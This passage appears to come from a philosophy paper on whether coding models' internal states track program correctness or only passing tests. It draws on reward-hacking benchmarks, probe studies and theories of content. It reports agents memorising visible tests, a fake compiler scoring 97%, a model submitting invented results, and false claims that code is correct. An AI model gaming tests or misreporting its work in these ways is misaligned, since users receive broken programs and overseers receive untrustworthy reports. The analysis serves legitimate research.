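In longer projects, tests and specification can agree completely and still leave room for false passes. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 projects, from a small data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature alone. A held-out suite combined the same features, as real use would, without adding any requirement to the specification. The measure is

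gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests.

The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests in every project, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one database project, a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Each of its parts worked alone, but they could not share information when a query used several of them.

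Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but the same gap would appear whether the agent wanted a correct database and lacked the skill to build one or wanted only to pass the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains much of the result. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing to work together were much more common.

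In the most extreme exploit, a supposed compiler that had memorised the visible tests scored 97% on them and 0% on the held-out suite. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out suite. The search software around the model ranked versions by their visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the false one. This is selection by test results on a small scale, and it would have happened whatever the model's aim.

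Adding visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the experimenters added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database project but rose by 25 points on the compiler project. The held-out tests are also a finite suite, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment can therefore distinguish passing the visible tests from passing a wider set of tests. It can prove a program incorrect, but a program that passes both suites could still be incorrect.

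### From 0.6% to 13.9%

Zhao and colleagues also cite a finding that reinforcement training raises the rate of exploits. It comes from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compares two models rather than one model before and after training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and pre-training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement directly from the base model. On identical tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

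The difference is too large to be chance, but the two models differ in all their training after pre-training, so reinforcement may not be the whole cause. Other developers' models show the same pattern. GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, against 11.8% for o3, whose training relied more heavily on reinforcement. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 0%, so a model can be trained partly by reinforcement without exploiting these tasks.

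Thaman then made the honest solutions harder while leaving the opportunities for exploits unchanged. The two Claude models' exploit rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. These results fit a model that prefers correct work but gives up on it when it takes too long, and they fit equally well a model whose only goal is success and which works honestly on simple tasks because that is the easiest way to succeed.

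Thaman's exploit rate does not neatly separate any two candidates, because it includes runs in which a model got the right answer by using information it was not meant to use. Other exploits do separate "checker returns success" from correctness. In one, R1-Zero submitted invented results and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was efficient. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and R1-Zero's "valid" could mean valid to the checker or to the user.

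| Study | Can separate | Leaves together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | "program is correct" from "these tests pass"; also "these tests pass" from "checker returns success" when a model edits tests | the two distal candidates, except when a correct program comes with disobedience |
| Wang and colleagues | following the documentation from following the tests | "these tests pass" and "user's intent met" |
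| Zhao and colleagues | "these tests pass" from passing a wider suite | an aim of passing and a failed attempt at correctness |
| Thaman | "checker returns success" from "program is correct", in some exploits | "checker returns success" and a mistaken view of what the user will accept |

None of these experiments rewarded the models, so none of them tests "reward register set". The models that Thaman and Zhong et al. studied date from 2024 and 2025. These studies show which distinctions an experiment can draw, but their rates are not reliable estimates for models of late 2026.

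### Probes for correctness

If behaviour fits several pairs of belief and aim, a natural next step is to look inside the model. Probe studies usually report an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, read the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, at the end of each of 444 programming problems, before the model had written any code. A probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, whether the first attempt would pass its tests. Longer problems are harder, and length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657, but the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length.

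Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, followed two larger models through 22,714 runs on real codebases. Their probes detected, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current code passed the benchmark's tests. For one of the models, they also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass after later edits. About 25 steps ahead, these predictions were still above chance, with an AUC of roughly 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other.

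A program's correctness can't have caused anything before the program exists, so Di Cicco's probe must be detecting something else. The obvious possibility is the problem's difficulty for this model. Difficulty alone can give a probe a high AUC. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A probe that distinguishes only the two problems, and gives every program for the easy one the same higher score, has an AUC of 0.90, even though it can't tell apart any two programs for the same problem.

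In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured the two abilities separately in Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They had each model read its own finished programs, and they trained probes on one programming language and applied them to another. Five methods of predicting whether a single program was correct, most of them based on internal activations, had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.81 over all programs, but between 0.58 and 0.64 when the comparison was limited to programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder in its original setting, a probe given only the problem scored 0.891, and one given the program too scored 0.886.

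Before the change of language, the probe for gpt-oss reached 0.77 on programs for the same problem, so it was detecting something about the programs. That advantage mostly disappeared when the language changed, and a state about correctness should not depend so much on whether a program is in Python or Java. The probe may be at fault, however, since a model could represent correctness in a form that this probe didn't learn to detect.

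Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to isolate correctness from everything that usually accompanies it. They introduced a single fault into each of a set of correct programs, much as one might make the median function pick the wrong middle value, and looked for a direction in the activations along which the correct and faulty versions differ. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, this direction scored 83.3% at separating new pairs made in the same way. But when used to pick the correct program out of four independently written ones, it succeeded 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction fitted to ordinary failed attempts succeeded 56.7% of the time on the same task.

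Apparently, the first direction tracked the difference between a program and a damaged copy of it. Rewriting the damaged copies with different names and structure barely changed the result, so the direction was not just tracking surface style. The same procedure did much better on another benchmark, HumanEval, where choices based on the direction were correct 47.6% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues tried many ways of extracting a direction and found none that worked best across models and benchmarks. So it is risky to speak of *the* correctness direction in a model, even before asking what it is about.

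### The label is a test result

A more basic limitation of all these probes is that their training labels count a program as "correct" if it passed its tests. The median program that goes wrong on even-length lists would be labeled correct if its suite contained only odd-length ones. The labels never distinguish "program is correct" from "these tests pass", so a probe trained on them can't resolve the disjunction between the two.

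More accurate probes would still not settle whether a model's state tracks correctness or passing the tests. Suppose that half of 1,000 programs are correct, and that the tests pass all of these and catch 90% of the rest. There are then 500 correct programs, 50 false passes and 450 failures. If the label is whether a program passes, as is usual, a state that tracked passing perfectly would have an AUC of 1, while one that tracked correctness perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.95, because it would group the 50 false passes with the failures. The probes in these studies score well below both, so their scores don't show which state they are reading. An AUC of 1 would favour passing, but the researchers would have trained the probe to find whatever predicts passing best.

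Preparing the data can even remove the most informative cases. Ribeiro and colleagues kept a deliberately altered program only if it failed the benchmark's tests. They treated those that passed as equivalent to the original and discarded them. Many probably were equivalent, but this step would also have discarded any program that was wrong only on untested inputs, and such programs could show whether the direction follows correctness or the tests. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that tests are only a proxy for correctness, and that a high score is weak evidence that a direction encodes correctness.

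When an agent runs tests as it works, Silva and colleagues' probe may identify passing code partly from the agent's memory of earlier test output. The state the probe reads would then be a record of a test result, which is the most proximal thing the model has seen.

Campos and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each program was correct, and trained separate probes to predict whether the answer was right. The models judged poorly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on passing programs and on failing ones) of 57% to 74%. A state behind such an answer is in one way more interesting for the question of content than a state that accompanies passing, because it can be wrong. It could be about correctness and still be mistaken a third of the time, but a probe trained to match the test results would treat those mistakes as noise.

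### Neurons for expected reward

Other researchers have described internal signals in terms of reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals like those in animal brains that track how much reward to expect. They define the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model will go on to get the final answer right:

V(s_t) = E[r(s_T) | s_t],

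where s_t is the text so far and r(s_T) is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates in a layer's activations were enough to predict this value, and Xu and colleagues call them value neurons. They identified a second small group, which they call dopamine neurons, that tracks the change in value from one step to the next:

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}),

where γ is a discount factor. If a model's chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when it finds the key step in a problem, then with γ = 1 the error is +0.5. In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the activity of a dopamine neuron peaks at such moments and drops sharply when the model makes a logical mistake.

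Xu and colleagues found value neurons, which signal expected reward, but most of their work used mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Expected reward therefore equaled expected correctness on every problem, and the neurons could equally well be called correctness neurons. They also found value neurons with MBPP+, a set of programming problems, but there the usual measure of success is passing the tests. The name "reward" is not evidence that the neurons represent "reward register set", just as calling the frog's mechanism a fly detector didn't settle what the frog represents.

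The sharp drops suggest that the model has a state that represents things going badly. Silva and colleagues report a similar finding by Tahimic and Cheng, who searched a model for features related to correct code and found directions that predicted errors but none that predicted correctness. Such a signal also raises the disjunction problem, since it could be about an incorrect program or about a test that will fail. If the tests are sound, every program that fails is incorrect, so the two differ only when an incorrect program passes. An experiment to distinguish them would have to check whether the signal appears in those cases.

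A direction for taking shortcuts would be more informative if it marked the difference between solving a task and merely satisfying its checker. Thaman measured only behaviour and leaves open whether a tendency to exploit corresponds to any identifiable structure inside a model. A state that registers that an evaluation is under way would be about the model's situation rather than the program, though it could help explain why a model behaves differently under test.

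### What intervening adds

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Silva and colleagues make this point about their own results and say that a causal claim would require steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction while it works and checking whether its edits change. Most theories of content require a state to have some use, so a direction that has no effect is a poor candidate for a representation, however well it correlates with correctness.

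Xu and colleagues used a cruder intervention, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. A model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Factual recall was mostly unaffected, which suggests that the neurons matter for reasoning in particular. This does not show that they represent reward, because removing anything that reasoning depends on would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

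Campos and colleagues intervened more precisely. They searched for a small part of a model's activations that controls its answer when asked whether a program is correct. While the model was judging one program, they replaced only that part with its counterpart from the judgement of another program. If the answer changed to match the second program's, that part controlled the answer. In some layers of gpt-oss, the replacement gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time. But after a change of language, a probe on the same part predicted whether the answer was *right* no better than a probe on random parts of the same size.

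A state can control a model's statements about correctness while carrying little information about whether those statements are true. Campos and colleagues add that an intervention may work through pathways the model does not normally use, in which case even the causal result is weaker evidence about the model's ordinary operation than it seems.

Steering also cannot distinguish between two contents when both would lead to the same action. Suppose strengthening a state makes a model submit its median function. Either a belief that the function is correct or a belief that it will pass the tests would have that effect. To tell them apart, we need a decision on which the two beliefs would lead to different actions.

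### An experiment that would separate passing from correctness

No study described here makes passing and correctness vary independently inside a model, but the experiment is feasible. It needs correctness labels that do not come from a sample of tests. One way to get them is to restrict the allowed inputs. If the median function only has to handle lists of one to five whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 177,155 possible lists, and a computer can run a program on all of them. For larger functions, a machine-checked proof would provide the labels.

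The researchers would then combine correct and incorrect programs with different test suites:

| | Passes the suite shown | Fails the suite shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct program | correct median function, four odd-length tests | same function, plus a mistaken test expecting 2 for [1, 2, 3, 10] |
| Incorrect program | function that is wrong on even-length lists, four odd-length tests | same function, plus a sound test expecting 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10] |

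The model reads the specification, the program and the suite, but sees no test results. The experiment uses many tasks, with equal numbers of programs in the four combinations of passing or failing and correct or incorrect, so whether a program passes gives no information about whether it is correct. The researchers train one probe for passing and another for correctness, and test both on new tasks. Because they compare only programs written for the same task, a probe that had learned to recognise difficult problems would do no better than chance. Tidy and untidy programs should also appear equally often in each combination.

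Both probes might succeed, since tracking both conditions would be useful to a model trained on thousands of bug reports. The researchers therefore test how the model uses each kind of information. While it processes the function that is wrong on even-length lists, they replace the part of its activations that the correctness probe reads with the corresponding part from when it processes the correct function. They then ask the model to predict the test results and to decide whether to use the function on a list of four numbers in a larger program. If the replacement leads the model to use the function but doesn't change its test prediction, the model is using that part as information about correctness. Replacing information about passing should have the opposite effect. Replacing random parts of the same size would serve as a control.

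Identifying the model's aim requires one more variation, because of the problem that Wang and colleagues' results raise. In some trials, the user says that the specification decides what counts as success. In others, the user says that only these tests matter, perhaps because the user is studying the tests. A model that aims at "user's intent met" should base its decision to submit on the correctness state in the first case and on the passing state in the second. A model that aims only at correctness or only at passing should use the same state in both. Adding a checker that the model knows is broken would similarly separate "these tests pass" from "checker returns success".

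### Identical results with different histories

The strongest result for correctness would be a state that occurs for the correct median function under both suites, never occurs for the faulty one, and determines whether the model submits. On Fodor's theory, a state's content depends only on what would cause it now, so this result would be strong evidence that the state is about correctness. On a historical theory, content depends on why training kept the state, and part of the reason may still be that the programs it led the model to submit passed hidden tests.

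The opposite result would be just as inconclusive. If the state occurred for the faulty function with the four odd-length tests, someone who thinks the state is about correctness could say that the model had made a mistake. The experiment shows when a state occurs and what it does, but on a historical theory, which occurrences are errors depends on what earlier ones achieved. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two models, which have identical weights but different histories, would therefore give the same results in every cell and under every intervention.

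Developers can investigate part of a model's history by repeating its training, whereas nobody can repeat a frog's evolution. They could take the model as it was before reinforcement and train two copies, one on the original test suites and one on suites that reject every incorrect program. If the state in question developed only in the first copy, the rewards for incorrect programs that passed would help to explain why it exists, and "program is correct" would be a poor account of its content. If it developed in both, those rewards were not needed. But every program rewarded in the second copy was correct and also passed its tests, so the experiment would not show whether the state is about being correct or about passing the tests.

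## Accepting that the content is indeterminate

Even if developers rewarded only correct programs, the rewards would not show whether a state is about "program is correct" or "these tests pass", and there may be no fact of the matter. Some philosophers hold that no fact determines which candidate a simple state is about, so a theory that leaves several candidates may be describing the state accurately. Bergman calls this view indeterminacy realism.

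### Indeterminate or only unknown

This view is stronger than the claim that we can't find out what the content is. Suppose a laboratory deletes the records of a training run, so nobody can tell whether false passes made up 1% or 30% of the rewarded programs. If the content of a state depends on that proportion, as it may on Millikan's theory, the state has a definite content that nobody will ever know. Now suppose the laboratory kept every record and researchers know everything about the finished model. If "these tests pass" and "program is correct" both still meet the conditions for being the content, further research won't help, and the content is indeterminate.

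Dennett (1990) argues in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that if we found a description of an author's intention in the author's brain, we would have a second text to interpret. The argument is aimed at the temptation to think that some hidden fact in the brain must have settled what an ambiguous text meant. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and, on a close call, signalled "out" with a thumb while shouting "safe". Dennett didn't know which call was the intended one, and a brain scan might have found both intentions.

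A code model can be in a similar position if it writes that a median function may fail on even-length lists and then submits the function anyway. Researchers might find that one internal state caused the sentence and another caused the submission, and still have to decide which, if either, expresses the model's judgement of the program. Asking the developers might not help. Dennett points out that a robot's design can change in response to its environment in ways its designers did not foresee, and a code model's developers never wrote its internal states.

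None of this shows that the content of any particular state is indeterminate. A theory that does not single out one candidate content may lack a condition that a better theory would include, so the realist needs an argument that the theory is not at fault.

### The comparison with vagueness

Bergman's first argument, from 2021, is that some indeterminacy does no harm. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet "bald" is a useful word. (The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that there is an exact number and that we can't know it, which would make "bald" a case of unknown content. Bergman follows the more common view that the meaning itself is unsettled.)

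Other kinds of indeterminacy would be fatal. Saul Kripke imagined an operation called quus, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and different results otherwise. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, their past use of "plus" fits both operations. The same argument applies to any word, so if past use alone fixed meaning, any future use would be as good as any other. Bergman thinks the frog's state is much more like "bald". It could be about flies, food or small dark moving things, but nobody thinks it is about pellets or distant helicopters. A frog that could understand a sentence with the same range of possible meanings would still know where to strike.

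The range for a code model's state is limited too. If the tests are sound, a correct program satisfies both "program is correct" and "these tests pass", while a function that returns the mean instead of the median satisfies neither. Programs B and C, which pass the four median tests without being correct, are borderline cases, like people with thinning hair.

The comparison is weaker if the tests are mistaken. If a suite includes a test that expects 2 for [1, 2, 3, 10], a correct function fails it, so no program can both be correct and pass the suite. Bergman acknowledges a similar difference between vagueness and the indeterminacy of simple representations. There are people whom everyone would call bald, but for some representations there may be no occasion on which every theorist would agree that they are true.

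Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness and indeterminacy of content are probably different in kind. If the sentence "my mother is tall" were vague because it had several exact contents, these might be "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and so on. The list would have to start and end somewhere, which brings back the sharp boundary that vague words seem to lack. Making it indeterminate which contents are on the list doesn't help, because a sentence that meets the conditions for having the contents P and Q, and also those for having Q and R, just has P, Q and R.

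Bergman prefers an explanation suggested by Millikan, on which the word "tall" is anchored to an extreme, roughly being as tall as a person can be. People can use the word successfully for anyone close enough to that extreme, but there is no exact point at which someone becomes close enough. On this account, it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for any one of the exact contents. The frog's state, by contrast, clearly meets the conditions for several contents at once.

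Both vagueness and indeterminacy could occur in a code model. If a state represented a program as "right on the inputs that test writers usually think of", its content would be vague, because "usually" is vague. If training gave a state two norms, one to occur only when the tests pass and the other to occur only when the program is correct, its content would be indeterminate in Bergman's sense, though neither norm is vague. The later paper therefore removes one support for realism, since realists can no longer cite vagueness as a familiar example of indeterminacy, but Bergman thinks realism doesn't need that support.

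### What theorists' disagreement shows

The second argument starts from philosophers' disagreement about what a good theory *should* say about the frog. Neander thinks the content should match what the frog can detect, and Millikan thinks it should make sense of what the frog does. Each has a reasonable idea of what content is for, and nobody has found a neutral way to weigh these ideas against each other. According to Bergman, the best explanation of the disagreement is that the frog's state has no single content.

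Bergman develops this into the claim that the frog's state has several contents. The norm to respond only to small dark moving things and the norm to respond only to food are both real, so philosophers are arguing about which one to call "content". Donald Davidson had defended a milder view, on which different interpretations can each describe a mind completely, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe the same temperature. On Bergman's view, a description that mentions only one of the frog's contents is incomplete.

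Artiga defines the indeterminacy problem as arising where a theory allows several contents but "science and common sense warrant a single content". Most philosophers who disagree about the content of the frog's state agree that it has only one, so Bergman has to explain away that agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a trait can have a chain of functions without the content being indeterminate, because a theory may take the content from only one of them. Neander's theory does this for the frog.

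There is similar disagreement about code models. Theories of content assign different contents to the same state, and researchers use different names for what they find, such as "value neurons" or representations of correctness.

For now, though, this disagreement is weaker evidence than the disagreement about the frog. Philosophers agree about what triggers the frog's state and what the frog eats, and still disagree about the content. Nobody has yet tested whether a code model's state follows passing or correctness when code has one without the other. Ignorance may explain much of the disagreement, and Bergman's argument would become stronger only if people still disagreed after seeing the results.

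### Whether several contents can do the work of one

Bergman proposes two tests for a theory that assigns several contents to a state. To be theoretically adequate, it must let content do what we expect content to do: set a standard that a state can fail to meet, make sense of behaviour, and specify what the state carries information about. To be extensionally adequate, it must account for the contents that people attribute.

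On the first test, Bergman argues that each content can set its own standard. If a frog's state occurs when an inedible speck flies past, the state meets one standard and fails another, so it is accurate only to a degree and in some respects. Philosophers usually think that a representation is either true or false. Bergman replies that accuracy may not be the same as truth, especially for states that are unlike sentences, but accepts that the realist must explain how we use sentences to say what is true.

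The two contents can also serve the other two purposes separately. "Insect" better explains the snap, and "speck" better describes what the state reliably indicates, so the two together tell us more than either alone. This defence works less well for code models because, if false passes earn full reward, "these tests pass" serves both purposes at least as well as "program is correct". Correctness adds something only when we ask what happens to the program afterwards.

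A broader objection is that indeterminate content explains very little. Suppose a model has to write a median function for a suite with the mistaken test that expects 2. If its aim is "these tests pass", we can predict that it will return 2. If its aim is "program is correct", we can predict 2.5. If we know only that its aim has both contents, we can't predict either. A realist could base a prediction on what the model has done in similar cases, but then its habits explain what it does and the content adds nothing. Indeterminate content therefore doesn't help us predict what a model will do when the candidate contents lead to different actions, which is when content is most useful.

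The second test is easier to pass in one respect, because a theory that gives a state several contents can explain why different people attribute different ones. But it also has to explain why each person attributes only one. Bergman borrows the philosopher Frances Egan's idea that researchers choose a content to suit what they want to explain. An engineer investigating reward hacking may say that a state is about the tests, while a user deciding whether to rely on a function may ask whether the state is about correctness. On Bergman's version, both are giving part of a longer description.

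That description may include parts nobody wants. The simple theory that Bergman defends also allows the frog's state to be about the image on its retina. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this or adopt a theory that allows fewer contents. For a code model, the same theory would probably allow the content "reward register set", because setting the register was a step in every success that training reinforced. It matters much more whether a model's aim is partly about its reward than whether a frog's state is partly about its retina.

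### Contents relative to a larger system

Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, tolerates indeterminacy for a different reason. A frog's state belongs to a prey-catching system, which is part of a system for filling the stomach, which is part of a system for digesting food. Each system has its own function. Papineau suggests that the state might mean "fly" for the first system, "stomach-filler" for the second and "nutrient source" for the third. We can then attribute any of these contents, as long as we specify the system.

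A code model is also part of larger systems. If we consider the model alone, a state that leads it to submit might be about the program or its tests. If we include the checker, the state might be about the checker returning success, and if we include the whole training set-up, it might be about the reward register being set.

Papineau considers the objection that a content must be definite to explain anything. He replies that we attribute contents to keep track of when behaviour will have certain further effects, and we may be interested in more than one effect. A model that enters the state will submit its program whether or not the program is correct. We should ask whether the tests passed if we want to know when the submission earned a reward, and whether the program is correct if we want to know when it will work for a user.

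In 1998 Papineau argued that only desires could give behaviour a definite end, but *Is Representation Rife?* withdraws that claim. It still holds that contents are determinate in a system of beliefs and desires, because a desire aims at one specific result and a belief is about whatever makes actions achieve it. Innate drives that combine with sensory states to trigger behaviour would be enough for such a system, so a code model might well qualify. But the definite content has to come from the desires, and a code model's desires are as hard to pin down as its beliefs.

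Shea also expects simple systems to have fairly indeterminate contents, because they have few specialised parts. This could mean that a state has several closely related contents, or that it has one definite content that our words are too precise to express. In the second case, a code model's state might represent something that "correct" and "passing" both only approximate.

The contents of different states also have to fit together. Shea discusses a brain system that judges the colour of a display of dots. One of its states could be about the colour of most of the dots or about the overall colour density, and another could be about which of these determines the reward. Either interpretation works if we apply it to both states, but mixing them explains the choices poorly. Suppose a code model has one state for how good its program is and another for what the task rewards. If each state has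 five candidate contents, there are 25 combinations, but only the five that match explain the model's behaviour well, and we can't tell which of those five is right just from the fact that they match.

### Thoughts that take part in reasoning

Most people would reject a theory on which their own beliefs have no definite content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that indeterminacy may not be a problem in frogs but says we still need to resolve it for human mental states. Bergman argues that reasoning resolves the indeterminacy by removing candidate contents from both ends of the in-order-to hierarchy.

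First, many kinds of evidence can produce the same belief, so it has no single trigger to be about. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore a dark speck if it has just heard the pop of an air gun. If the frog's state were about specks, the frog would have learned to miss some of them. It makes more sense to say that the state was about food or flies and that the frog became better at recognising them. Second, the same belief can lead to many kinds of action, so it isn't about the conditions for the success of any particular one. That leaves the condition on which all its uses depend, which for the belief that *p* is *p* itself.

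Bergman calls this argument "somewhat impressionistic", and reports Schulte's suggestion that the frog's state might change its content as the frog learns.

Some code models reason in words before they act. Such a model might conclude from "the tests pass" that the checker will accept its median function. From "the program is correct", it might also conclude that the function returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10] and that a larger program can rely on it. If the model regularly draws the extra conclusions only from the second thought, we have good reason to give the two thoughts different contents. The model can also reach the second thought by many routes, such as reading the code or proving that it meets the specification. By Bergman's argument, the second thought should be about correctness.

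However, the second thought could instead mean "the program would pass any test that someone is likely to write", which would support almost all the same conclusions. To tell the two meanings apart, we would have to see how the model reasons about inputs that nobody is likely to test.

Martínez raises a related problem about human beliefs. No one could have acted successfully on a belief that there was food inside the volcano Pinatubo during an eruption, so past successes may not determine what such a belief is about. The same problem might arise for a model's thought that its function is correct for lists too long for any computer to store. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can deal with such cases but leaves the defence for later work.

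Even if the written thoughts have definite contents, the states that produce the code may not. Frogs use separate visual channels to catch prey and to avoid obstacles, and brain damage can disrupt either one without the other. If the state that makes a model submit its program plays no part in its written reasoning, Bergman's argument gives no reason to think that state's content is any more definite. A model could then have a definite thought that its program is incorrect and still submit it because of a state whose content is indeterminate.

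### Whether programs B and C are mistakes

Suppose a model's state for a good program occurs both for B, which mishandles even-length lists, and for C, which stores the test answers. Suppose also that the state's contents include "these tests pass" and "program is correct". On Bergman's view, the first content is accurate and the second is inaccurate, so the state is both a success and an error when it occurs for either program. A more cautious realist could call the state an error only when it is wrong on every candidate content, and say that it is neither a success nor an error for B and C. It would then be an error only for a function that also fails the tests, such as the one that returns the mean.

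The programs are still wrong, whatever theory we hold about the model's states. B returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 10], where the specification requires 2.5. But the explanation that the model mistakenly took B to be correct becomes doubtful. This is a loss for developers, who would like to know whether a model misjudged its program or was only ever aiming to pass the tests. A model that misjudged its program needs to get better at judging programs, whereas one that was only aiming to pass the tests needs a different aim.

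If accuracy comes in degrees, the two false passes can still be distinguished. If the function only has to handle lists of one to five whole numbers from 0 to 10, B is right on about 93% of the possible lists and C on about 0.6%. Most rewarded programs probably worked on many inputs outside their tests, as B does but C does not. The state is therefore less accurate when it occurs for C, although both programs earn the same reward.

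The model may also think differently about C than about B. It could write B without noticing the problem with even-length lists. If it writes "this will pass, but it won't work on other lists" and then submits C, it has a fairly definite thought that C is incorrect. In that case, submitting C isn't a mistake about correctness, even if the state that led to the submission is indeterminate.

### False statements and lies

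Suppose the model's reply to the user includes the sentence "This function is correct for every list of numbers." If those words have their ordinary English meaning, the sentence is false for both B and C, whatever the content of the state that produced it.

The word "correct" may be less clear, since some programmers use it for any program that passes its tests. *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025), an article on teleosemantics and the philosopher W. V. Quine's doubts about fixed meanings, treats such openness as useful because people can settle shared assumptions through practice. After finding a bug in a function that had passed every test, a programming team might settle the meaning of "correct" by agreeing to use it only for functions that meet their specifications. From then on, the model's claim to the team that B is correct would be false, but what the model's state is about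 would remain unsettled.

On a common definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. A model that wrote B and never noticed the problem doesn't believe that B is incorrect, so its false statement that B is correct isn't a lie. It isn't clearly an honest mistake either, because that would require the model to believe that B is correct, and the state behind the statement may be no more about correctness than about passing the tests.

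The case for calling the statement a lie is much stronger if the model has just written that C won't work on other lists, because the statement then contradicts the model's own definite thought. But the definition also requires an intention to deceive, and that intention would be a directive state with its own content. The model might be aiming to make the user believe something false, or only to produce the kind of report that usually follows a submission. If there is no fact about which aim it has, there is also no fact about whether the statement is a lie. The statement is still false, and the model had the information to avoid making it.

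A user can reduce the uncertainty by asking a question on which the candidates differ. If the user asks whether B returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10] and the model says yes, nobody can defend the answer by saying the model meant only that the four tests had passed.
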